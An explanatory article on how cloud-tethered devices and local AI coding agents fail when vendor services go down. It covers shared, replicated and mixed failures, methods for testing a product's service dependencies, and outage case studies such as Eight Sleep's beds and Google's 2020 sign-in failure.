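# When a vendor's cloud fails and installed devices, applications and AI agents fail with it

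## How one server fault can break many separate devices

Cloud-tethered software runs on its owner's device but needs its maker's servers for some or all of its functions. Examples include a video doorbell, a thermostat that takes its schedule from a phone app, and an AI coding assistant on a laptop. An installed copy is one such device or one installation of a program. A vendor service is a function the copy calls on the maker's side, such as sign-in, commands, settings or an AI model. The copies are in different homes and offices and are otherwise unrelated, but they all call the same service.

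Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices*, analyzed five widely used smart home platforms, including Samsung's SmartThings, and found the same arrangement of device, phone app and cloud in each. The device logs in to the cloud with its own ID, keeps a connection open, reports its state and waits for commands. Automation rules usually run in the cloud too. If a rule turns on the air conditioner when the room passes 70°F, the thermometer reports the temperature to the cloud and the cloud sends the command to the air conditioner, so the rule depends on the cloud even when both devices are on the same wall.

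The SmartThings cloud also stores the identities of all the devices in a home and issues the access tokens that let one device or app reach another, according to *Sovereign* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2020). Samsung counted 120 million active SmartThings users at the end of 2020. Zhang and colleagues doubt that much of this has to happen in the cloud, and attribute cloud control mostly to business incentives. They argue that a home's control logic needs little computing power, and they built a prototype that runs it in the house. They acknowledge that a controller in the house can also fail and stop the home's devices from working, so their devices exchange messages directly. Even so, a failed home controller would affect only that home.

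### Shared, replicated and mixed failures

A shared failure is a fault in one common service that affects every user and ends for all of them when somebody repairs the service, without the users having to do anything. For example, when a webmail provider's servers go down, none of its users can read their mail until an engineer restarts the servers.

A single server fault differs from a replicated failure, in which the same fault is present in many separate copies and somebody has to repair each one. If a carmaker has fitted the same defective airbag to 300,000 cars, for example, finding the defect repairs none of them. Each owner has to bring the car to a garage, and some take months to do so and others never do.

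Cloud-tethered software can also have mixed failures, which have one common cause but whose effects or repairs lie partly in the separate copies. Say a thermostat maker's server sends out a settings file with an error in it, and every thermostat that loads the file crashes. The maker corrects the file within the hour, but any thermostat that crashes before it can join the network can't download the correction, so someone has to reset it by hand. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did roughly this to Windows computers. In other mixed failures, the copy is undamaged and will work again once its server returns, but the outage does harm at the device in the meantime, as owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds found in October 2025.

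These cases differ in where the cause lies, where the harm falls and where the repair must happen. All three are in the service in a pure shared failure, and in the copies in a pure replicated failure. In a mixed failure, they can be split between the service and the copies.

| Failure | Where the cause lies | Where the harm falls | Where the repair must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmail outage (shared) | Provider's servers | The mail service, for every user | Provider's servers |
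| Defective airbag (replicated) | Every car | Every car | Every car |
| Thermostats that cannot take commands during an outage (mixed) | Vendor's servers | Each home | Vendor's servers, plus any home where a pipe has frozen |
| Faulty settings file (mixed) | One file on the vendor's servers | Each thermostat | The file, then each thermostat that cannot fetch the new one |
| AI model that begins to make bad edits (mixed) | The provider's model | Files on each user's machine | The model, then each user's files |

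The boundaries are not sharp. A webmail outage that loses a user's half-written email does that user a little harm, but too little to justify classifying the outage as mixed. The distinction matters when the installed copies still need a lot of repair after the servers recover. A vendor that monitors only its own servers will then declare the incident over while many customers' thermostats still don't work.

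### The same average with a much larger spread

A common cause also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose a vendor has sold one million copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day.

If the copies fail independently, as light bulbs do, the number of failures in a day follows a binomial distribution. The mean is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day differs from the mean, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. On almost every day, between 900 and 1,100 copies fail.

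Now suppose that the copies never fail by themselves, but that all of them need one service, which is down on 1 day in 1,000. All million copies fail on that day, and none fail on the other days. The mean is still 1,000 failures a day, but the standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 31,600. That is a thousand times as large as when copies fail independently. The ratio is the square root of the number of copies, so it grows as the vendor sells more.

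A single owner cannot tell whether copies fail independently or all at once, since their own copy fails on one day in 1,000 either way. The difference matters to whoever has to repair all the copies. Among a million copies, independent failures average 1,000 a day, so a team that can repair 1,100 a day can keep up with them. If one failure leaves all million copies in need of a visit, the same team needs 909 days, or about two and a half years.

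Past experience is also a poorer guide to future failures when devices share a cause of failure. When devices fail independently, one day's count of failures gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. But the single service, with a 0.1% chance of an outage each day, has about a 69% chance (0.999^365) of getting through a year without one, so a buyer learns little from hearing that a product had no outage last year.

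Real products fall between the two extremes. An outage may hit only one region, and some copies will be switched off or on an older version when a bad file goes out. In general, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*], where *N* is the number of copies, *p* the daily chance of failure and *ρ* the correlation between the failures of any two copies. Setting *ρ* to 0 gives the independent case, and 1 gives the single service. With a million copies, a correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to spot by watching a handful of copies, raises the standard deviation from 32 to about 3,160.

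The single service can still need far fewer repairs than the independent copies. Over 1,000 days the independent copies need about a million separate repairs, whereas an outage of the single service needs only one if it leaves no lasting fault in the copies. The bad case is a single fault that breaks many copies, each of which must then be repaired separately.

### Where the idea of a tethered device comes from

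The term "tethered device" comes from legal scholars whose main concern was not outages. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) describes the move from personal computers, on which anyone could install anything, to products such as the iPhone and the TiVo video recorder. Jonathan Zittrain called these products appliances because they were easy to use and hard to tinker with, and tethered because their vendors could easily change them remotely, long after the sale. He acknowledged that this let vendors fix security holes as they appeared and add features at no extra charge.

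Zittrain's main example was a patent case. TiVo sued the satellite-television company EchoStar in 2004 and won before a Texas jury. In August 2006 the court ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes within 30 days. Millions of boxes were in customers' homes at the time, but nobody would have had to visit them. The boxes contacted EchoStar periodically for new software, so one update on the central server would have disabled recording in each box as it checked in. The order was on hold when Zittrain wrote, and no recorder had yet been disabled.

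Zittrain feared that courts and governments could reach into people's homes through the vendor, whether to block a use, remove a recording or listen in. He wrote that an appliance a vendor can control this way is "rented instead of owned", even if the buyer has paid for it in full. He had the same worry about programs that run on a provider's servers, because users may be unable to keep an older version after the provider changes it. He mentioned loss of service only in passing, writing that software on the web has many advantages "at least so long as one's Internet connection does not fail". But if a server can disable every recorder in response to a court order, a fault in that server can also disable them all by accident.

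*The Tethered Economy* (2019), by the legal scholars Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, extended the idea to consumer goods in general. It covers products "persistently linked to the seller", which combine hardware, software and continuing service in one purchase. Buying a household appliance then becomes as complicated as choosing a mobile phone, because the buyer has to consider running costs, compatibility and whether they can ever switch to another provider. The paper argues that harms to individual buyers and to competition reinforce each other.

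*Living in a 'tethered' economy* (Case Western Reserve University, 2020) reports Perzanowski's definition of tethering as a strategy of making an item depend on the company "for its ordinary use". Zittrain's tether is a connection through which the vendor can change the copy, while Perzanowski's is one the copy needs in order to work. Many products have both, but a product could have either one alone. An outage does its damage through the product's dependence on the connection, and a bad update does its damage through the vendor's power to change the copy. A recorder that works offline but accepts new software every night would keep recording through an outage, but a bad update could break it.

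The Consumer Federation of America (2024) used the phrase "software tethering" for making a device's functions rely on embedded software that ties it to the manufacturer's servers. It objected to companies that put existing features behind a subscription or shut a product down. In 2016, for example, owners of the Revolv home hub learned that their hubs would stop working, two years after the smart-home company Nest had bought the business. A server outage can disable a hub in much the same way, though the hub may work again if the server comes back. Consumer Reports, U.S. PIRG and 15 other groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to require that a product's core functions keep working if the internet connection fails or the software updates stop.

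### The parts of a local agent

A local agent is a newer kind of cloud-tethered software that runs on the user's machine and lets an AI model act there, for instance by editing files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are local agents for software developers. A local agent has up to four parts, and only some of them are on the user's machine.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* separates the model, which reasons, from the tools, which act. Claude Code supplies the tools and controls what information the model receives. Anthropic's glossary calls such a program a harness and figuratively describes Claude as "the model inside it". The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on a provider's servers, and Claude Code reaches it over the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains.

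When a user asks for a failing test to be fixed, the program sends the request to the hosted model, which replies with an instruction to run the tests. The program runs them on the user's machine and sends back the output. The model then requests a file, reads it, requests a change to it and has the tests run again. The task can take dozens of such steps, and the program needs the hosted model for each decision. If the model becomes unreachable partway through, the files stay as the last completed step left them.

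Tool servers give an agent extra functions, such as search or access to a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A tool server can run on the user's machine or remotely, and the diagram in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) shows both kinds. The protocol's overview gives as examples a file-system server that the application launches on the user's machine and the server of Sentry, an error-tracking company, which runs on Sentry's platform. According to the overview, a local server typically serves one client, while a remote one typically serves many. A crash of the file-system server therefore affects one user, while a crash of Sentry's server affects everyone whose agent relies on it.

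The last part is managed policy, the rules an organisation sets centrally to limit what an agent may do on its members' machines. An employer might forbid the agent to read password files, or require a person's approval before it runs certain commands. The program on the user's machine enforces the rules, but the rules can come from elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, administrators can keep the policy on a server, from which Claude Code fetches it and saves a local copy, or place it directly on each machine as a file or through device-management software. Codex has a similar choice. For business customers, it can fetch the rules from OpenAI's service, store a signed copy and apply them locally, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. An individual user whose account isn't tied to an employer may have no managed policy.

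Some sessions of these products run remotely. When someone uses Claude Code on the web, it works on a copy of their code on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and their own computer does little more than display the session. In a local session, Claude Code edits files on the user's disk. It saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit on the same machine. The snapshots do not cover changes the agent makes to a remote database, so whoever runs the database has to repair those.

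## Finding out which vendor services a product needs

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly describe the parts of their agents, but someone who buys a thermostat or doorbell usually has to test it to find out which vendor services it needs. The tester lists every service the product calls, cuts its internet connection and tries each function, then blocks the services one at a time. Next, the tester restarts the product offline and then reconnects it. Each step can expose a problem that the others miss.

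| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List the services | Which servers the product contacts | Whether the product needs them |
| Cut the internet | Which functions work without any vendor service | Which service each failed function needed |
| Block one service at a time | Which service a function needs | Whether the product can start with no connection at all |
| Restart while offline | Whether the product needs a service to start | Whether it recovers when the connection returns |
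| Reconnect | Whether the product recovers by itself and delivers the data it stored | What happens when many copies reconnect together |

### Listing the services

A device finds a server by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. A home router can usually record these lookups, even if the device encrypts everything else it sends. The tester should use every function during the recording, including rare ones such as a software update, because the recording shows only the services that the device contacted in that time. In *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026), researchers watched 20 server programs for three minutes and reconstructed the 32 connections between them. But they had written the programs themselves and called each one at a steady rate, and they acknowledge that they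 have no evidence about code that runs rarely.

Some of the missing addresses may be in the product's code. In *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) extracted addresses from 61,500 abandoned Android apps that a classifier had identified as companions to smart devices. Every app contained at least one domain that was unreachable, had changed owner or appeared on a blocklist. Searching the code can find services that the tester never triggered, as well as some that no longer exist.

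The list is more useful with a row for each function. *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices* (Buchmann, 2026) has such a table for smart fridges from Bosch, Samsung and LG, based on their manuals and web pages. It matches eight uses, such as cooling, shopping and remote control, to the devices, connections and organisations each one needs. Only cooling needed neither a network connection nor an outside organisation. But Buchmann concluded that even cooling is at risk in the long run, because the owner may need an outside service to set the temperature. Keeping food cold and changing the temperature therefore belong in separate rows, since a fridge could do the first during an outage but not the second.

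### Testing with the internet cut

In the second step, the tester disconnects the router from the internet but leaves the home Wi-Fi on. *Closing the Blinds* (Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster, 2017) reports this test on seven products. Four kept limited functions and three became unusable.

Yadav, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices*, ran a more detailed test on eight devices, using equipment from 2018. Products have changed since then, so the results are history, but the method is still a good model. The devices were a Hive home hub, a TP-Link smart plug, a Google Home Mini speaker, an Amazon Echo Dot speaker, an Arlo camera base station, a Foobot air quality monitor, a Nest smoke alarm and a D-Link motion sensor. The researchers took them through seven states:

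1. Everything on
2. Internet off
3. Internet on again
4. Router off
5. Router on, with the internet still off
6. Internet on again
7. Each device restarted in turn, with the internet on

The internet stayed off for an hour in the second state. Only the plug and the smoke alarm worked as usual. The two speakers still responded to their wake words but could only tell the user to check the connection, and the apps for the other four devices showed them as offline.

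The paper's summary table does not match this account, because it marks all eight devices as only partly functional. It also lists the network protocols each device lost, and the plug and the alarm both lost some. "Partial" may therefore describe the devices' traffic rather than what their owners could do with them, but Yadav and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The paper's abstract and conclusion also cite the Hive thermostat as an example of a device that stopped working properly without a connection, although its job seems to need only local information. The claim may be right, but the paper gives no data for it. The list of tested equipment includes a Hive hub and motion sensor but no thermostat.

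The smoke alarm's good result is weaker than it looks because the alarm normally contacts Nest's servers only twice a day. It sent and received nothing during the hour, so it never detected that the connection was gone. A disconnection test has to last longer than the longest gap between a device's calls to its vendor, which for this alarm means more than half a day. Some products are also allowed to keep working for a set grace period after their last successful contact, so they will pass any test that ends before that period does.

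*Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (2024) found that 21 of 41 consumer devices could not communicate with their apps over the local network. The paper counted this as a breach of a guideline from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that a device should continue to function if its cloud service fails. But a thermostat with no local link to its app might still hold the last temperature its owner chose, so the count is better evidence that owners would lose control of their devices through the app than that the devices would stop working completely.

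Products that do their work locally can keep running much better when they lose their connection to the cloud. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses on-site equipment to predict the temperatures of refrigerated goods. During a field trial, the system lost its internet connection for 22.4 hours but kept predicting and logging, and lost only remote access. A flat sensor battery was more disruptive, stopping predictions for 16.9 hours.

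Testers can also use a vendor's description of how its product behaves offline to help decide what to test. Home Assistant, whose home-automation software runs in the house, warns that the internet is still needed for devices that work only through their maker's cloud, for Home Assistant's own cloud features such as remote access, and for updates.

### Blocking one destination at a time

When a function fails with the internet cut, the tester still doesn't know which service it needed. In *Blocking without Breaking*, Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) automated the search for 31 smart home devices. They chose a main function for each device, such as showing live video or switching on a kettle, and recorded the destinations it contacted. Then they blocked the destinations one at a time. For each, they switched the device off and on, waited two minutes, triggered the function with a phone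 app or a synthetic voice, and checked the app's screen or the device's traffic to see whether it worked. Some devices occasionally fail even with a good connection, so the researchers made at least ten attempts and accepted a result only when 80% of them agreed.

The 31 devices contacted 119 destinations, 62 of which were not needed for the devices' main functions. Sixteen devices contacted at least one unneeded destination, and Amazon's Fire TV contacted 11. With each device's own unneeded destinations blocked, the main functions worked in all 217 attempts over a week.

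Whether a service is necessary depends on the device and the function. Putting all 62 destinations on one blocking list would have broken three of the devices, because two Amazon addresses were each unnecessary for one device but essential for two others. The Allure speaker did not need Amazon's general service address, but the Echo Dot and the Fire TV did. The Fire TV could play YouTube without the address that processes voice commands, but the Echo Dot and the Allure could not answer questions without it. Four existing ad-blocking lists contained none of the addresses that the devices needed, so the problem came from merging results across devices.

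Mandalari and colleagues therefore tested at least three more functions per device. Five devices had to contact an additional destination for one of these functions. The Honeywell thermostat, for example, needed one to adjust the temperature according to the weather.

A destination that a function does not need today may still matter later. One of the unneeded destinations appears, from its name, to be the firmware update server for Samsung's hub. The hub can switch on a lamp without this server but may need it to receive a fix if its software breaks. The server therefore belongs on the dependency list, even though blocking it has no visible effect.

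The test conditions also affect which destinations appear necessary. Mandalari and colleagues put the phone on a different network from the device, so that every command had to pass through the internet, and found that a TP-Link plug needed one destination. Yadav and colleagues had their phone on the same Wi-Fi as a TP-Link plug and could control it without internet access. Both results can be correct, because only the first test required commands to pass through the internet. An earlier pilot by Mandalari, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), *Towards Automatic Identification and Blocking of Non-Critical IoT Traffic Destinations*, tried both arrangements and found that a TP-Link bulb needed its vendor's servers in each. It is therefore unsafe to assume that one product works offline because another from the same maker does.

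Backup servers also complicate the results. In the 2021 study, the researchers kept each unneeded destination blocked while they tested the rest. A device that can use either of two servers keeps working when the first is blocked and fails when the second is blocked too, so only the second is listed as necessary. The researchers never blocked DNS or the servers that set a device's clock, so they could not find failures caused by losing them. A connection to a blocked address usually fails at once, whereas a malfunctioning server may accept a connection and then never reply, so testers should also try slow replies and error messages.

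A classifier might one day replace some of this work. *Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway* (2025) describes one trained on traffic from eight devices. It could classify new destinations for those devices but did not adapt well to other devices, so a new product still needs its own test.

### Restarting offline and reconnecting

A running device may hold its sign-in, settings and the correct time in memory. A power cut can erase these and take down the home's internet connection at the same time, so the device has to restart offline. Yadav and colleagues did not test this, because they restarted the devices only after the internet had returned. Mandalari and colleagues restarted devices before each attempt, but with most services still available. To test this case, the tester unplugs the device while the internet is off, plugs it back in, and tries every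 function again. For a program on a laptop, the tester restarts the computer offline and opens the program.

*Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025) reports tests of milder interruptions, in which researchers disconnected each device from Wi-Fi ten times and restarted the router three times. The devices' sign-in remained valid every time. The paper treats this as a security weakness, though it helps a device get through an outage. Restarting a router does not switch off the devices, so these results do not show whether the sign-in would survive a power cut.

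Reconnection needs its own test because a device can work offline and then recover badly. *A Testing Tool for IoT Systems Operating with Limited Network Connectivity* (2021) suggests checking during the interruption whether the system warns its user, whether it stores new data and for how long, and whether other parts of the system are notified that a device is offline. It also suggests checking after reconnection that the stored data arrives and is still consistent.

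Yadav and colleagues found that recovery depended on whether the router had also been restarted. When they restored the internet after the first cut, the smart plug and the motion sensor sent only DNS and clock requests, and the Google speaker was still only partly functional an hour later. When they restored it after also restarting the router, all the devices returned to normal but generated nearly ten times as much traffic as after the first cut. Across a vendor's whole customer base, such bursts can overload a service that has only just recovered. After the router restarted, the Echo Dot joined the university's open Wi-Fi instead, so a tester should make sure that a supposedly offline device has no other network in range.

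### Services behind the vendor's own servers

Tests at the device find only the first server in a chain. If a doorbell connects to its maker's server and that server runs in Amazon's cloud, the doorbell also depends on Amazon. *Deep Dive into the IoT Backend Ecosystem* (Saidi, Matic and colleagues, 2022) traced such links for 16 platforms that companies use to run connected devices. It did this by identifying which network announced each server's address. Nine platforms used their own infrastructure, Oracle's used both its own and other companies' clouds, and six relied on other companies' clouds. Of those six, the Bosch, Cisco and Sierra Wireless platforms ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

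On 7 December 2021, during the study, AWS had a major outage in its US-East-1 region in Northern Virginia. Saidi and colleagues saw the effects in traffic from a European internet provider with more than 15 million broadband lines. For one platform, which they did not name, traffic from servers in the eastern United States fell by more than 14.5%, to well below the previous week's minimum. The number of homes in contact with those servers fell only slightly, because the devices kept trying to connect. A vendor that judged the outage by counting the devices contacting it would have underestimated the problem.

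The outage had hardly any effect on the platforms that depended on AWS or on the anonymous platform, because their customers at this provider mostly used AWS servers in Europe. Saidi and colleagues had no comparable data on American homes, where the outage may have affected the same platforms more. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which cloud it uses and in which regions.

US-East-1 failed again in October 2025. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) cites an incident report that attributes the outage to the DNS records of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. Two automatic processes had interfered with each other, an error called a race condition. A product can depend on DynamoDB through its maker's servers without contacting it directly, so no test in the home would add DynamoDB to the list of services the product needs.

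### How downtime adds up along a chain

Suppose an agent needs four services for a task: a hosted model, a sign-in service, a policy service and a remote tool server. Each is up 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. A year has 8,760 hours, so each service is down for 8,760 × 0.001, or about 9 hours a year. All four are up together for 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, of the time. The task is therefore unavailable to the agent for 8,760 × (1 − 0.999⁴), or about 35 hours a year.

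Cloud services often share a cause of failure, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. If anything, it makes this estimate slightly pessimistic. The agent would lose only 9 hours if the four services always failed together, and just over 35 if their outages never overlapped.

Independence matters far more for backups. If a product can use either of two services that are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down together for only about 32 seconds a year. If both run in the same cloud region and always fail together, the product is down for about 9 hours a year, the same as with no backup.

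The 99.9% figure may also be too high for a hosted model. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) counted 709 disruptions of between one and 24 hours at 17 AI model vendors from January 2025 to October 2026, totaling 2,586.5 hours. That averages about 85 hours per vendor per year, or 99.0% uptime. Using 99.0% in the chain raises the agent's yearly downtime from 35 hours to about 111. An individual user might lose less, since a disruption may not affect every model or customer.

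### A dependency list for a coding agent

The same steps work for a local agent, and its vendor may already publish a list of addresses for network administrators. The list for Kiro, a coding agent, groups every domain by function. Signing in to Kiro opens the user's web browser, which ignores the command-line program's proxy settings. A tester who blocks services through those settings would therefore miss the sign-in service.

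A list of the services a product needs can go out of date quickly. Mandalari and colleagues saw no change in their devices' destinations over six months, but Anthropic's list for Claude Code has grown. An older version had only three entries (the model, usage statistics and error reports), and newer guidance also covers sign-in addresses and the website safety check. Anyone who keeps a dependency list should record the program's version beside it and repeat the tests after major updates.

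Guides from other companies may conflict with the vendor's. According to *Claude Code Proxy Setup*, sign-in still goes to Anthropic when a customer reaches the model through another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's own documentation, both the model traffic and the sign-in go to that provider. Anthropic is the better authority, and a tester can check this by blocking its sign-in addresses. Even with another provider, the agent still checks a site's safety with Anthropic when it fetches a web page, unless someone has turned the check off.

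The list should also separate the agent from the software it writes. Wu studied people who run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, about a third fewer accounts than normal released new trading programs, while the programs already in use traded as before. The blockchain does not record who uses AI, but the timing suggests that many of these developers needed AI to write their programs but not to run them.

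The table below covers Claude Code running on a developer's own machine and connecting directly to Anthropic. It draws on Anthropic's documentation and, for updates and release notes, on *Claude Code Proxy Setup*. The last column gives the expected effect of losing each service, inferred from the service's purpose. A tester should confirm each effect by blocking that service.

| Service | Who runs it | What it is for | Expected effect if it is unreachable |
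|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Anthropic | Every decision in a task | The task stops after its last completed step |
| Sign-in | Anthropic | Access to the user's account | New users cannot start; signed-in users may be able to continue for a time |
| Managed policy | Anthropic, or the employer if it puts the rules on each machine | Limits on what the agent may do | The agent has only its saved copy of the rules, or none |
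| Remote tool server | The tool's operator | Extra functions such as search | Tasks that need the tool fail or stall |
| Local tool server | The user's machine | Extra functions such as file access | No effect, unless the tool itself calls an outside service |
| Website safety check | Anthropic | Fetching web pages | Fetches may fail unless someone has turned the check off |
| Code host | A company such as GitHub | Sharing code with colleagues | Local edits continue, but the developer cannot upload them |
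| Program updates | Anthropic; Google's storage service for versions before 2.1.116 | New versions and corrections | The program stays on its current version, faults included |
| Release notes and plugin statistics | GitHub | Information for the user | Probably little, though faulty release notes once crashed the program |
| Usage statistics | Anthropic | Monitoring by the vendor | None, since the user can turn them off |

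## Choosing what a device does when the service does not answer

Once a maker knows which functions depend on a vendor service, it has to decide how the device handles each one during an outage. The device can stop the function, hold the last setting, offer local control, or let the function run without a check that the service normally makes. One product can combine several of these options.

Engineers say a device "fails closed" if it stops working when the service cannot check something, such as whether a user has paid, and "fails open" if it keeps working without the check. A device that holds its last setting continues as it was, so a thermostat at 68°F stays at 68°F. Local control lets the owner operate the device without the vendor, such as with a dial on the wall or a phone within Bluetooth range. A device that needs both commands and permission from its vendor needs a way to handle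 the loss of each, such as holding its last setting when no command arrives and failing open when permission cannot be checked.

| Product | Harm if it stops | Harm if it works without the check | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-door lock | Residents cannot get in, or cannot get out during a fire | Anyone can walk in | Local control: a handle inside, and stored codes and a metal key outside |
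| Home heating | Pipes may freeze | Little, since heating seldom needs a permission check | Hold the last temperature, with a dial for changes |
| Security camera | A burglary goes unrecorded | Strangers may see inside the home | Keep recording to a memory card, but refuse new viewers |
| Paid application | A paying customer cannot work | Somebody uses it free for a while | Fail open for a limited time, then let the user read but not edit |

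Security and safety conflict most clearly in locks. A lock that opens whenever it loses contact with its maker's service is useless against a burglar who can cut the house's internet line, but one that stays locked from both sides could trap people in a fire. The trade calls an electric lock fail-safe if it opens when it loses power and fail-secure if it stays locked. The maker of a front-door lock can avoid the conflict by using an inside handle that always works mechanically and letting people outside enter codes already stored in the lock. An outage then prevents only remote unlocking and the creation of new codes.

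Holding the last setting is suitable only if that setting is safe throughout the outage. A living room can stay at 68°F for days, but a portable heater on full power needs a built-in timer, because its owner may have planned to switch it off by phone. With ordinary heating, losing the app may matter little. The Daily Beast's *Massive Google Outage Turned Smart Homes Into Zombies* describes a four-hour outage in which one owner could not operate a Nest thermostat wirelessly, which he acknowledged was a fairly minor inconvenience.

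Footage that a camera fails to record during an outage cannot be recovered later. Stacey on IoT's *It's time for smart home devices to have local failover options* reports that Nest cameras captured no video during a 17-hour outage, which Google attributed to a faulty server update. The article proposes local storage and notes that a $20 Wyze camera already accepted a memory card. It also quotes an owner of a PetNet automatic feeder who complained that a cat had gone hungry for over a week during a service disruption. A feeding schedule stored on the device would have kept the feeder working.

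### The beds that would not cool down

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats or cools the sleeper to between 55°F and 110°F, and a motorized base that tilts the bed. Owners control both through a phone app. The AWS outage that began at about 3 a.m. US Eastern time on October 20, 2025, took down Eight Sleep's servers. Some owners woke up on very hot beds, others could not lower a raised one, and one woman unplugged hers from the wall, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*.

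A device's built-in controls may not work locally. Harding reported in *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* (2025) that the Pod's own temperature controls worked only with an internet connection. One owner woke up too hot, tapped the control repeatedly without feeling the usual vibration, and learned why only in the morning.

It is less clear why the controls needed the internet. In a comment under Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* (2025), an owner claimed that the controls stop working unless Eight Sleep's servers have approved the user within the last 24 hours. That doesn't fit the reports well, because a bed in contact with the servers until 3 a.m. should have had almost a full day left, yet people lost control the same night. Either the limit was shorter than the owner thought, or something else disabled the controls.

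It is also unclear whether the outage made any bed hotter or left it at the temperature it had already reached. Even holding that temperature would have been a poor result, because Eight Sleep's Autopilot feature adjusts the temperature as the user sleeps, and the setting at 3 a.m. may have been meant for only part of the night. A safer design would return the bed to a mild temperature after a set time and always let the owner lower it by hand.

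Matteo Franceschetti, Eight Sleep's chief executive, apologized the same day and promised to make the product outage-proof. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), a co-founder said the company began shipping an "outage mode" on Tuesday, the day after the failure. But the company's engineers wrote on Wednesday that a gradual rollout had begun that day. The mode reached the beds as a firmware update, so they must already have had the Bluetooth hardware it uses. Harding mentions a user who said Eight Sleep had told him after an outage in June that it was working on an offline mode.

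According to Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, Backup Mode connects the phone app directly to the Pod over Bluetooth and lets the owner turn the bed on or off, change the temperature, flatten the base and silence an alarm. The Pod stores its sleep data and sends it to the servers when they return. But Autopilot stops, owners cannot save new alarms, and the Pod won't turn itself on at the usual bedtime. The last limit is a little surprising, since a fixed bedtime needs only a clock and a stored setting.

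The Pod starts Backup Mode automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi. When the Wi-Fi works but the cloud is down, as in October, Eight Sleep's incident team has to enable it for the affected Pods. The company does not explain how that instruction reaches a Pod whose usual servers are unreachable. If the Pod also started Backup Mode after several failed calls to the cloud, it would not depend on staff noticing an overnight outage.

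Other makers had already built basic control into the bed. Sleep Number tells customers they can adjust firmness without Wi-Fi, though they may lose sleep reports and some automatic features. Perfectly Snug's *Buttons on the side of the Smart Topper* describes a heated and cooled topper that can be controlled with just two buttons and needs the app only for setup and preferences. Both descriptions come from the makers, but a buyer can easily test them. Harding suggests that Eight Sleep had a commercial reason for its design, because Pod buyers have to take at least a year's Autopilot subscription, starting at $199, and a bed that worked fully offline would make that harder to justify.

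### Three outages of Google and Apple services

Sign-in is a common cause of shared failures because so many otherwise separate functions depend on it. Google's outage of 14 December 2020 began in its User ID Service, which keeps an identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people signed in. Google's incident report, which SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes at length, traces the fault back two months:

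1. In October, Google registered the service with a new system for allocating storage, but left parts of the old system in place.
2. The old system wrongly reported that the service was using no storage.
3. A grace period on enforcing storage limits postponed the effect. When it ended, automatic controls reduced the service's allowance.
4. The account database could no longer save changes, and most of the data that the service read from it was soon out of date.
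5. The service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, "for security reasons", so sign-in checks failed around the world.

The Google outage lasted 47 minutes. At its height, Google returned errors on virtually all signed-in traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. Search, which people can use without an account, stayed up, but home devices did not. Meyer (2020), in *Google outage takes out Gmail, YouTube, Meet, Classroom, Stadia, and more*, quotes someone whose bedside lights still worked but had to be turned on by hand because Google Home was down.

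Google's service failed closed for a good reason. If someone changes a password after a theft, a service using an outdated record might still accept the thief's session. But the same rule covered company email and bedside lamps, and using an hour-old account record would have posed little risk for the lamps. According to IT World Canada, the changes Google promised included preventing its quota system from making rapid global changes, helping the account database cope with failed writes, and limiting the effect of future User ID failures on its cloud services.

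The outage also disabled tools that Google's staff used, which delayed the company's announcements, according to its preliminary statement in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020). Meyer reports that Google's status page showed no problem for about the first half hour. A fallback that staff have to switch on, like Eight Sleep's, could be delayed as long.

Google Home failed again on the night of 17 August 2026. *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* (Schenck, 2026) reports that speakers did not respond to voice commands and smart displays hung on blank screens, but the Home app on a phone could still control devices. Some users had trouble for nearly 12 hours. Google said it had fixed the problem but did not give a cause, so nobody outside the company can tell whether sign-in was involved. At least one route to the devices still worked,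 so an owner who knew about the app could have used it to turn off the lights.

During the Google Home outage, many owners assumed that their own equipment had broken. Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* reports that they restarted devices and routers, and that some did a factory reset. In many cases this made no difference, and some Nest Hubs remained on a loading screen. A factory reset is a bad idea during an outage because it erases the saved settings and sign-in, and the device then needs the vendor's servers for setup. An on-screen message that the service was down and that a reset would not help could have saved owners the work.

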